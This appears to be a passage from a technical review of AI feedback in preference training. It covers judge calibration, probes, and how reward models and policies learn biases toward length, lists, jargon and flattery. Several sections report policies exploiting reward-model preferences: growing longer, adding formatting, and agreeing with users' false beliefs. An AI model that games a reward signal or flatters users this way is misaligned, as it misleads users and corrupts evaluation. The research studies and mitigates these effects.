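The flat result for GPT-4 has another weakness. In each experiment, the same kind of labeller supplied the training labels and judged the finished answers, so GPT-4 was judging policies trained on its own preferences. If a policy had learned to exploit a preference that GPT-4 doesn't share with people, its win rate would have kept rising.

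#### What people thought of the trained policies

Dubois and colleagues also had people compare several policies' answers with Davinci003's:

| Policy | Wins against Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, human labels | 55% |
| Best of 16 answers, human labels | 51% |
| Reinforcement learning, single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Starting model | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning, noisy simulated labels | 43% |

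The policy trained on noisy simulated labels was no better than the starting model, while training on GPT-4's consistent labels improved the starting model by 6 points. Part of that gap may come from the weaker annotators in the simulated pool rather than from the flipped labels. Dubois and colleagues conclude that simulating people more faithfully produces a worse policy, and they recommend using a single consistent judge to train policies meant for deployment.

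Human labels still led by 5 points, about two standard errors with 805 test instructions. They may have had an advantage because they were for answers from the model that the researchers went on to train. In Google's comparison, where the two kinds of label tied, the human labels were for other models' answers. Human labels may also have done better here because crowd workers supplied both the labels and the final judgments.

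Clamping a label to 0.6 gives the same loss, on average, as flipping a hard label 40% of the time. But Anthropic's clamp seemed to help, while AlpacaFarm's flips did harm. One difference is that a clamped label always favors the judge's choice, while a flipped label favors the other answer, and a reward model with limited data learns some of these errors. A developer who wants less certain labels should therefore soften them rather than add errors.

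### Measuring calibration

How much to soften the labels depends on how overconfident the judge is. A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people agree with it. For example, people would choose its preferred answer in 80% of the pairs where it gives that answer a probability of 80%.

Calibration is a weaker requirement than matching people's preference probability on each pair. A judge that reports 80% for every pair in a group is still calibrated if people are unanimous on half the pairs and split 60 to 40 on the rest. Calibration is also much easier to check, since one human choice per pair is enough if there are many pairs.

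The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ judgments into $M$ bins by confidence. For each bin $B_m$, they take the difference between the judge's average confidence and the share of its choices that people shared, then average the differences, weighted by the number of judgments in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{agreement}(B_m)-\mathrm{confidence}(B_m)\big|.$$

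The Brier score needs no bins. With $p_i$ for the judge's confidence in its choice on pair $i$, and $z_i$ equal to 1 if the person agreed and 0 otherwise, it is

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-z_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both. Here is an invented judge's record on 100 pairs:

| Judge's confidence | Pairs | Pairs where the person agreed | Gap | Confidence after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
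| 60% | 40 | 22 (55%) | 5 points | 55% |
| 80% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 10 points | 67% |
| 95% | 30 | 24 (80%) | 15 points | 81% |

The ECE is $0.4\times0.05+0.3\times0.10+0.3\times0.15=0.095$, and the Brier score is 0.221. The judge agreed with people on 67 pairs in total. If it had made the same choices but reported 67% confidence every time, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would no longer help distinguish close pairs from clear ones. The Brier score would still be 0.221, because the better calibration would offset the lost information about individual pairs.

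#### Temperature scaling

The last column of the table uses temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds by the same number $T$:

$$p_T=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

Researchers choose the $T$ that best predicts a held-out set of human choices. Values above 1 pull probabilities toward 50%. In the example, $T=2$ lowers the ECE from 0.095 to about 0.014 and the Brier score from 0.221 to 0.210. The judge's choices stay the same, so its agreement rate does too.

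Setting $T=2$ has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling $\beta$. It halves both the preference for better answers and any bonus for length, so the reward model still trades quality for length at the same rate. A single $T$ also can't correct a judge that is overconfident on one kind of pair and underconfident on another. That problem requires checking calibration across several groups at once.

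### How well current judges are calibrated

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, tested eight open models from 8 to 109 billion parameters on human votes from LM Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena. All eight reasoned in writing before choosing. The researchers obtained each judge's confidence in several ways, including these three:

| Source of the confidence | ECE across the eight judges |
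|---|---|
| The judge states it | 0.09 to 0.22 |
| Share of 10 runs with the same verdict | 0.07 to 0.33 |
| A probe trained on the judge's internal activations | 0.04 to 0.17 |

Running a judge repeatedly to estimate its preference probability, as the first section described, was often worse than asking it for a number. A judge can give the same wrong verdict every time, which makes it look certain. Three of the judges had extra training in evaluating answers. Their accuracy differed from that of the models they were built from, but their calibration was similar.

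The probe had an advantage in this comparison because, unlike the other two methods, it was trained on labelled pairs from the same dataset. That advantage disappeared on RewardBench, a set of mostly easier comparisons that the probe had not seen in training. There, the ECE was between 0.07 and 0.19 for the probe and no more than 0.08 for stated confidence. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the judges were right often enough on RewardBench to justify their high confidence, whereas the probe had learned to give lower confidence. A correction fitted on hard pairs can make a judge underconfident on easy ones.

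#### Whether reasoning makes judges overconfident

The effect of reasoning depends on how researchers obtain the probability. In *Constitutional AI*, reasoning made the token probabilities too extreme because it had already stated the verdict. Reasoning may help when the judge writes its confidence as a number. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning lowered the ECE from 0.118 to 0.087 for Gemma-2-9B and from 0.185 to 0.169 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

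They also measured the two models' token probabilities. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, removed about a third of the ECE, lowering it from 0.129 to 0.083 for Gemma and from 0.210 to 0.153 for Qwen. But the choices in this study came from Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than people. It voted ten times on each test pair under randomly chosen personas, so the results show how well the models predicted Gemini's simulated public.

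*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) also found that stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities. On 490 pairs, the average gap between probability and outcome, counting each bin equally, was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Most token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8. In the lowest bin, the first answer's average token probability of winning was 3%, but it won 31% of those comparisons.

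By contrast, the token probabilities in *Constitutional AI* were well calibrated. One possible reason is that Anthropic's labelling model had not been trained as an assistant, while most judges today have. The tests also differ, since Anthropic's comparisons had answers that the researchers considered correct. A judge's confidence may match its accuracy on such questions and still be a poor guide to how divided people are on others. The same caution applies to *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which tested 14 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct.

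The most encouraging results come from judges calibrated with human choices. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) had eight judges score pairs of answers, then fitted one number per judge to convert the difference between two scores into a probability. Seven judges then had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.027 and 0.058. The eighth, Qwen3.5-27B, was still overconfident, with an ECE of 0.10.

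The researchers used only pairs where the person had named a winner for the fit, but then applied it to all pairs. A judge could therefore pass this test and still give confident labels to answers that people consider equal, as several judges did on the safety comparisons in *PRIMEAPE*.

### Preference signals inside the judge

A language model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, before it produces a verdict. A probe is a small model trained to predict something from these activations. Radharapu and colleagues used probes to predict whether the judge's verdict is right. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained probes to predict which answer people preferred, without using the verdict.

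The largest gain was on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the answer that looks better on the surface is the worse one. Across 50 open models, verdicts averaged over both answer orders matched the human label only 45.6% of the time, while probes on the same models' activations matched it 84.6% of the time.

Much of this gain could come from length, since always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9%. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of length and eight other surface features before training the probes. Accuracy fell to 68.6%, well above the 50.7% that probes reached after training on shuffled labels. So the activations contain useful information that is missing from the verdicts, but less than the first figure suggests.

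The gains were much smaller on ordinary preference data:

| Benchmark | Verdict, averaged over both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 58.2% | 55.5% |

On Anthropic's data, swapping the order of the answers and averaging the two verdicts worked better than the probe and needed no human labels. Across eight benchmarks, the probe's gain over a single verdict was largest where answer length alone predicted the human labels well. A developer can check how well length predicts the labels before training a probe.

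Mukherjee and Sitaram also used the probe to label training data. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with DPO on LLMBar pairs, then tested whether it ranked 80 new pairs correctly. It ranked 46.3% correctly after training on the judge's verdicts, 78.7% with the probe's labels and 82.5% with human labels. On RewardBench 2, where the judge's verdicts were already good, the figures were 90.6%, 93.1% and 96.0% respectively. Neither test included human judgments of the policy's own answers, so it's unclear how much better those answers would be.

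The probe learns from human labels which activations predict the answer people prefer, but the judge may never have used those activations to choose, a distinction Mukherjee and Sitaram also make. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the judge identified the preferred answer and reported the other one. Such a probe resembles a reward model in which only the last layer has been trained, so it isn't surprising that it sometimes predicts people's choices better than the judge's verdict, which had no such training.

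### The case for a consistent judge

If human labels vary partly because people make mistakes, a judge that doesn't vary might be an improvement. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the share of noisy pairs in preference data at 20% to 40%. When a tired annotator clicks on the wrong answer, a judge has no reason to copy the mistake, and the poor results of AlpacaFarm's noisy policy show how much random errors can harm a trained model.

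But some disagreement reflects different values or different readings of the question. Li and colleagues argue that reducing it to one verdict erases minority views. AlpacaFarm's 35% figure for people doesn't show how much of the variation is error, because it compares one person's label with other people's. A person who misread the answers and a person with unusual taste count the same. To separate them, researchers would need to show the same people the same pairs again later.

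With its best prompt in AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 differed from the human majority on 32% of pairs, and because its labels were consistent, asking it again would have corrected few of those disagreements. Human labels were noisier, but their random errors partly average out, which may be why they trained a better policy than GPT-4's labels did.

A judge can be consistent without being certain, though. If it reports 60% every time it sees the same pair, it is consistent, and its label still records that many people would choose the other answer. The argument for consistent judges is a good reason to avoid random flips, but not to use labels near 0 or 1.

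Labels can represent disagreement without added errors. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) describes a 2025 method that prompts a judge once for each of several human annotators, each time with examples of that person's choices, and averages the resulting probabilities. The variation then comes from real differences between people rather than from random label flips, as in AlpacaFarm.

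Li and colleagues instead trained judges to predict the split in opinion. They trained Gemma on 50,000 pairs with one vote each, using the Brier score as the reward. They also fine-tuned a copy on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, also 50,000 votes in total. The first model had the better Brier score on new pairs, 0.095 compared with 0.126, and the result was similar for Qwen. The two models learned by different methods, so the number of pairs may not explain the whole difference. Gemini again supplied the votes. If the result holds for human votes, developers could train a judge to estimate how divided people are without collecting several votes on any pair.

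## How a taste for length and style passes from labels to reward models

The earlier calculations showed that temperature scaling can't correct a judge's bias towards long or flattering answers, and that a reward model trained on enough labels learns this bias in full. With real labels, nobody knows the size of the bias in advance. Researchers have to work out which features raise a reward model's scores, whether people prefer those features too, and where the model's preference came from.

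In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues did this for five features of an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

The researchers had GPT-4o write pairs of answers that were meant to differ in only one feature. Long answers also tend to contain more information, so high scores for them would be weak evidence that a reward model favors length itself. For length, GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote the answer to make it longer, and then rewrote the long version to make it shorter again. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so any quirks introduced by rewriting should appear in both.

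The researchers tested each feature with 100 questions. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For flattery, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, where a specific answer should clearly be better. Three people compared each pair of answers, and the majority decided. Paid raters judged four of the features, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required expertise, so those judges knew what the experiment was testing.

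The pairs aren't perfectly matched. In the paper's example for length, the short answer names three benefits of exercise. The long one also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, and its prose is much heavier. A reader could prefer the long answer for its extra facts or dislike it for its style.

### What the models preferred and what people preferred

The researchers tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. They also tested three AI judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

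On average, the reward models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, while a majority of people preferred it in 33.7%. The models scored the answer with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, slightly under half, compared with 20.9% for people. They scored the answer with lists higher in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people preferred it.

People chose the flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. But the AI judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

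Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. (The paper's term for this is "miscalibration", but it is a disagreement rate, unlike the calibration errors in the previous section.) Part of this comes from disagreement among the people themselves. On the length pairs, 71.9% of votes matched the majority of the three raters, and on the flattery pairs 74.1% did, compared with the 75% expected if each rater had tossed a coin. Three other raters might well have reached a different majority on many of these pairs, so no model could have matched the majority closely.

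The overall shares are more trustworthy. People chose the longer answer in 33.7% of votes. Random votes would pull that share toward 50%, so people may dislike the padded answers more than the figure shows.

### Tracing the preferences to the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data to find out where the preferences came from. When only one answer in a pair was structured as a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. They then measured how strongly each feature correlated with the choice in the rewritten pairs. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's.

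The labels in the training data favoured lists, which explains well why the reward models learned to favour them too. The labels also slightly favoured jargon, which may have led the models to tolerate it.

Length is harder to explain this way. In the training data, length correlated with the labels about as much as it did with people's votes on the rewritten pairs, where people mostly chose the shorter answer. If the labels didn't reward length, the reward models' preference for it must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from the language models they were built on or from learning to reward something that usually accompanies length. The same problem arises for vagueness, where the gap between the reward models and people was among the largest.

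### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual data augmentation adds training pairs in which only the rejected answer has the unwanted feature. To discourage vagueness, for example, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer was vague and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to make it vague. They then paired this rewrite with the original chosen answer, which they labeled as the better of the two. They generated 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature and trained the reward models further on them.

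Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the models and people preferred the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and accuracy on RewardBench barely changed. The results for each feature were much less even:

| Feature | Change in how often the models preferred it | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 points | −22.7 points (−36.0 to −9.4) |
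| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. For lists and flattery, it may have got worse, because the reward models already favoured those features no more than people did, and training on the new pairs made the models favour them less than people do. A developer therefore needs to know how much people like a feature before training against it.

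The researchers also trained a model on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. Its preference for longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above people's 33.7%, and its preference for jargon fell to about 23%, close to people's 20.9%. Accuracy on RewardBench dropped by about 0.9%.

GPT-4o used the same instructions to add the features to the training pairs and the test pairs, so the models may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's version of jargon or vagueness. If so, the improvement would be smaller on answers written in other ways.

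### Twelve biases in JudgeBiasBench

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests which of two answers a model prefers when their content is nearly the same. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a feature can make a worse answer win. Its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers twelve biases. Seven concern style: length, attractive formatting, flattery, citations of authorities, a confident tone, an emotional tone, and details that sound concrete. The other five are the order of the answers, a claim that most people prefer one of them, a phrase between the answers that makes the second look like a revision of the first, a statement of the writer's gender, and a statement of the writer's race.

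The researchers started with human-labelled pairs from Nvidia's HelpSteer3. For the seven biases of style, Gemini 2.0 Flash removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the rewritten answers, and the researchers kept only pairs where it still chose the answer people had preferred. The measure is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that the change turns into wrong ones:

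$$\text{bias sensitivity rate}=\frac{\text{pairs judged correctly before the change and wrongly after it}}{\text{pairs judged correctly before the change}}.$$

The table shows seven of the 18 judges and reward models they tested. The newest of the 18 date from 2025.

| Model | All biases tested | Length | Formatting | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (judge) | 10.2% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 8.1% |
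| DeepSeek-R1 (judge) | 11.8% | 22.5% | 17.6% | 9.2% |
| o4-mini (judge) | 12.3% | 30.5% | 13.7% | 14.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (judge) | 35.2% | 66.0% | 41.1% | 39.7% |
| Auto-J-13B (judge trained for evaluation) | 38.5% | 73.8% | 61.9% | 50.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B (reward model) | 11.4% | 15.5% | 20.4% | 13.7% |
| RewardBench 2's Llama 8B Instruct (reward model) | 23.3% | 38.2% | 35.2% | 19.8% |

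The two reward models in the table were almost equally accurate on the original pairs, at 83.0% and 83.1%, but the second was twice as sensitive to the biases. The low rates for flattery among the best judges are compatible with the 75% to 85% in the earlier experiment, since a preference for flattery may decide a close comparison without outweighing a real mistake.

Some of the reversals are noise, because any change to an answer can alter a verdict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong ones to correct ones, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. Auto-J changed 1,149 correct verdicts to wrong ones and only 201 wrong ones to correct ones, and its accuracy fell from 65.6% to 44.5%.

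The filter probably hides some bias, because the researchers discarded a pair both when a long, padded answer misled Gemini 2.5 Pro and when the rewrite had really become the better answer. Only 291 of the 500 length pairs remained. Two annotators checked 100 of those and found that the originally better answer was still better in 97, but this check can't show why the discarded pairs failed the filter.

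Reward models were especially sensitive to statements of identity, such as "I am a woman" or "I am black", at the start of the better answer. One model reversed 55% of its correct choices when the statement mentioned race. This could be prejudice, but such an opening is also strange from an AI assistant, and the benchmark has no equally strange but neutral opening for comparison.

#### Robust judges may dislike the feature

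A judge that penalized every long answer would do very well on the length test, because the added length is always in the worse answer. The test may therefore overstate the benefit of Zhou and colleagues' own remedy, which resembles counterfactual data augmentation. They used GPT-4o to write extra rejected answers that contained errors and displayed one of the features. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B and trained with these answers reversed 12.2% of its correct verdicts, compared with 33.3% for one trained on ordinary pairs.

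But the new model was right on 80.5% of the altered pairs and only 75.5% of the originals. Adding a misleading feature should not make a comparison easier, so the model had probably learned to treat the features as signs of a worse answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues saw the same overcorrection with lists and flattery, which they could detect because they compared the models with people's preferences.

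### From the label to the policy

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined labels and reward models, and Zhou and colleagues examined judges and reward models, but neither study trained a policy. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) traced the preference for bold text and lists from labels to policies.

The researchers first removed the formatting from answers and had GPT-4 Turbo compare each stripped answer with the original. It preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.8% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Formatting could also reverse a preference based on content. Two models gave the same correct answer to a question about the length of a building's shadow, and GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous explanation. When the researchers put parts of the other explanation in bold, GPT-4 preferred that one instead.

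To test whether a preference for formatting passes from labels to reward models, researchers removed all answers with the formatting being tested from the training data, then added a small number of pairs in which the formatted answer won. When pairs favoring lists made up 0.7% of the training data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of pairs favoring bold text raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. A few hundred pairs were enough to cause these shifts, probably because nothing else in the data contradicted them. They should have a smaller effect in ordinary data, where formatted answers sometimes lose.

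Finally, the researchers used these reward models to train policies based on Llama 3 8B. DPO made bold text and lists more common, especially whichever feature the reward model favoured more. Online training amplified the formatting further, because the reward model kept labelling the policy's new answers. One round of online DPO with 20,000 prompts had about as much effect as offline DPO with 60,000.

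#### Policies that grew longer

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested the same steps for length. They trained LLaMA 7B policies on three datasets with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. People labelled the first dataset, StackExchange upvotes supplied the labels for the second, and a model generated the third from prompts for better and worse replies. To estimate how much of the gain in reward came from length, they grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each group.

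| Source of the preferences | Average length before and after | Share of the reward gain within groups of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 to 230 tokens | 2% |
| Upvotes | 203 to 257 | 53% |
| Generated replies | 59 to 94 | 27% |

With human labels, nearly all of the increase in reward came from longer answers. Only about 2% came from other changes, and this estimate is rough because answer lengths before and after training overlapped little. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share from other changes was still only 15%.

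They then replaced the learned reward with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length and ignored their content. The resulting policies beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets. The policies trained with the learned rewards won 58%, 58% and 63%. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators chose the winners, and they may favour length themselves.

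But length alone doesn't explain those wins. Singhal and colleagues had the starting model generate eight answers to each question in the human-labelled dataset and kept the longest. These answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. They suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to write more.

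#### Policies that agreed more

Shapira and colleagues found that a model endorsed users' false beliefs more often after PPO training than before, as expected. But PPO also changes many other things about a model, so their best-of-$n$ experiment, described earlier, is better evidence that the reward model caused the flattery.

### What AI labels add to people's own biases

Reward models trained on human labels also learn to favour length. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation between length and reward for a model trained on Anthropic's human-labelled dialogues. The doubling in length that Singhal and colleagues found also came from human labels. In Google's comparison, summaries grew almost equally long with human and AI feedback. So a policy that becomes wordier after training on AI labels might have become wordier with human labels too.

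Zhang and colleagues compared the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers in several datasets:

| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 192 words | 160 words | 20% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 | 239 | 36% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, scoring four qualities separately | 198 | 175 | 13% |

GPT-4 seems to favour length more than people do on AlpacaEval and less on UltraFeedback. The datasets contain different answers, so neither gap can be attributed to the labeller alone. But the smaller gap on UltraFeedback fits Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that scoring qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness separately reduces the influence of style. They also found that GPT-4 favoured emojis and links, while people did not.

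The cleanest way to measure what AI labels add is to have people and AI judges compare the same matched pairs. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which made this comparison, the AI judges differed from people most on length and vagueness, and they also favoured flattery far more than people did. The study provides less evidence about which labels gave the reward models their preferences. It describes the Skywork labels as human, but the collection includes OffsetBias, a dataset that Zhou and colleagues say contains generated answers that look good but have serious errors.

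#### Whose beliefs the answer flatters

Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models*, which found that people's labels also favoured answers matching the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

The paid raters who chose flattering answers only half the time were reading replies to somebody else's opinion. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is stronger when people judge answers to their own prompts, because they hold the mistaken belief themselves. If they are right, votes from a service's own users would reward agreement more than the paid raters did, and AI judges' extra preference for flattery would look smaller by comparison.

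Shapira and colleagues think their results support AI feedback based on explicit rules, which could avoid people's biases. But GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet strongly favored flattering responses when used as judges, which is a reason to doubt that it would. Those judges had only a general instruction to choose the better response, though, and a rule against flattery might have changed their choices.

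A developer can also correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreeing answers that prevents training from making agreement more common. With $\beta$ as the weight of the KL penalty, it is

$$\lambda=\max\!\Big(0,\ \beta\log\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\Big),$$

where each $m$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the starting model's agreeing or correcting answers. If all agreeing answers scored 0.5 and all correcting answers scored 0, the penalty would be 0.5, exactly cancelling the advantage. The calculation needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a policy could learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a policy with this penalty.

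### When longer answers are better

A longer answer may deserve to win, since it can cover more of the question, explain a step that a short answer skips, or include a warning. Singhal and colleagues themselves raise this objection, which applies to much of this research. Their reward model relied mostly on length to predict human choices. When they balanced the human-labelled data so that length no longer predicted the choice, the model's preference for length disappeared, but its accuracy on held-out human choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing.

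People on Chatbot Arena chose answers that were 20% longer, but in the matched pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people rejected most of the padded answers. This suggests that they mainly like what longer answers usually contain. The paper's raters had to justify each choice in writing, though, so they may have read more carefully than visitors to Chatbot Arena. Still, useful detail can't explain the error of a reward model that prefers padding in 60% of pairs when people prefer it in 34%.

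Matched pairs can't show how much a policy has improved, because its new answers differ from the old ones in many ways at once. Length-adjusted evaluation, such as the length correction in Google's comparison, tries to estimate this. The best-known version is the length-controlled AlpacaEval, which, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, also uses a logistic regression. In simplified form, with $d$ for the difference in length in hundreds of words, the regression is

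$$\log\frac{P(\text{win})}{1-P(\text{win})}=a+b\,d,$$

and the adjusted win rate, for answers of equal length, is $\sigma(a)$. Suppose a trained policy's answers are always 100 words longer than the baseline's and win 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If data from other models put $b$ at 0.3, then $a$ is 0.11, and the adjusted win rate is about 53%.

As with Google's correction, the adjusted figure isn't necessarily fairer. The regression can't separate the judge's taste for length from the value of the extra words, because $b$ includes both.

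Corrections to the reward model have the same limitation. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relationship between length and reward, which is more realistic than assuming that every extra word adds the same reward. But removing everything that varies with length would also remove any credit for useful detail. *RRM* (2024) reports that a corrected reward model led to policies that gave shorter answers, which by itself doesn't show that the answers were better.

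Human votes on the same answers would help separate the judge's bias from the value of the extra words. A developer could fit the regression separately to the AI judge's choices and to people's. If $b$ were 0.3 for the judge and 0.1 for people, each extra 100 words would raise an answer's log-odds of being chosen by 0.2 more with the judge than with people. The remaining 0.1 could reflect useful content or people's own taste for length, and matched pairs could help distinguish the two.

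## When one model teaches, labels and evaluates

Developers often use the same strong model to write example answers for a smaller model to imitate, label pairs of answers for preference training, and score the trained model. If the score rises, the labels may have improved the smaller model, but the gain may also come from imitating the strong model's example answers or from matching its preferences more closely.

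### Feedback or imitation

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested whether a strong model is more useful for comparing answers or for writing them. They trained several open base models, including Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, using about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a public dataset with answers from GPT-3.5.

To test feedback, they first fine-tuned each base model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. They kept this stage short because Llama 7B had improved very little after the first 10% of examples. They then had GPT-4 label pairs of answers to the other 90% and used DPO to train the model on those labels. Each pair contained one answer from the fine-tuned model and one from GPT-3.5, which produced better models than pairing two of the model's own answers.

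To test imitation, they fine-tuned the same base models on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, without preference labels. GPT-4 then compared every model's answers with Davinci003's on 805 AlpacaEval instructions.

For most base models, training on AI feedback raised the win rate by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5, though Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's labels. But the models that imitated GPT-4 did at least as well as those trained on feedback in every case. The result was similar when Claude replaced GPT-4 as writer, labeller and evaluator.

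Sharma and colleagues then also used GPT-4's answers in the feedback method, in both the imitation stage and the preference pairs. The models had a much higher win rate before DPO, and DPO added little or nothing. Feedback had helped mainly when the model writing the example answers was weaker than the model labelling the pairs.

#### The simulated explanation

To explain this, the researchers simulated a problem with 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The teacher's answers were mostly near the 80th percentile and the student's near the 40th. One policy imitated 500,000 of the teacher's answers. Another learned a reward from 500,000 correctly labelled pairs of the student's answers and moved to the exact optimum described in the first section, with $\beta=0.1$. The policy that imitated the teacher gave better answers on average, because the student's pairs contained hardly any excellent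 answers to learn from.

The optimal policy depends heavily on the policy that training starts from. Suppose the student writes an excellent answer once in a million attempts, and that answer scores 1 point higher than its usual ones. At $\beta=0.1$, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that answer by about 22,000, so the trained student still writes it only about 2% of the time. This also assumes the reward model scores the answer correctly, although it was probably never trained on one like it.

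The simulation fits the first experiment, where the best answers in the pairs came from GPT-3.5. It doesn't explain why DPO added so little when the pairs contained GPT-4's answers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the base models may have had little room to improve. They found some support for this when they swapped two models' training pairs. Win rates depended far more on the model than on whose answers GPT-4 had labelled. Llama 7B won 45.0% of comparisons after training on pairs with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's, while Mistral 7B won 71.1% with its own and 68.5% with Llama's.

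#### What this means for AI feedback

Many open models of the time had learned first from GPT-3.5's answers and then from GPT-4's labels. Part of their improvement therefore came from learning from a stronger model, and training on GPT-4's answers could have provided that part at least as well. Labels may not be cheaper than answers either, since GPT-4 has to read two answers to produce one label.

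But AI feedback can do more than transfer ability from a stronger model. In Google's experiments, people preferred the trained dialogue policy to its starting model even when the starting model had itself given the feedback. A developer training the strongest model available also has no better model to imitate. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their result to human feedback, because people find it much harder to write a good answer than to recognise one.

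No one seems to have directly repeated the experiment on newer models. The original used GPT-4 from March 2023 and the first Claude. The simulation suggests that feedback can work better once the student sometimes writes better answers than the teacher usually does. That is more likely with today's small models than it was with Llama 7B, although better teachers also make it harder.

### The labeller as evaluator

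Sharma and colleagues deliberately used the same model, with the same prompt, to label the training pairs and to score the policies. If the evaluator's preferences had differed from the labeller's, feedback might have looked worse for that reason alone. Using one model for both jobs favoured feedback, so it is surprising that imitation did as well or better.

When the same model labels the training data and evaluates the trained policy, any bias the policy learns from the labels can count as an improvement. AlpacaFarm had this problem when GPT-4 scored policies trained on its own labels, and no human raters checked the results.

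The imitating models may also have had an advantage, because they had learned to write like the model that evaluated them. The effect on the result depends on how much judges favour their own writing.

### Whether judges favour their own answers

A strong model may choose its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested judges on questions with checkable answers and found that much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was deserved. Harmful self-preference appeared mostly on questions that the judge had answered wrongly.

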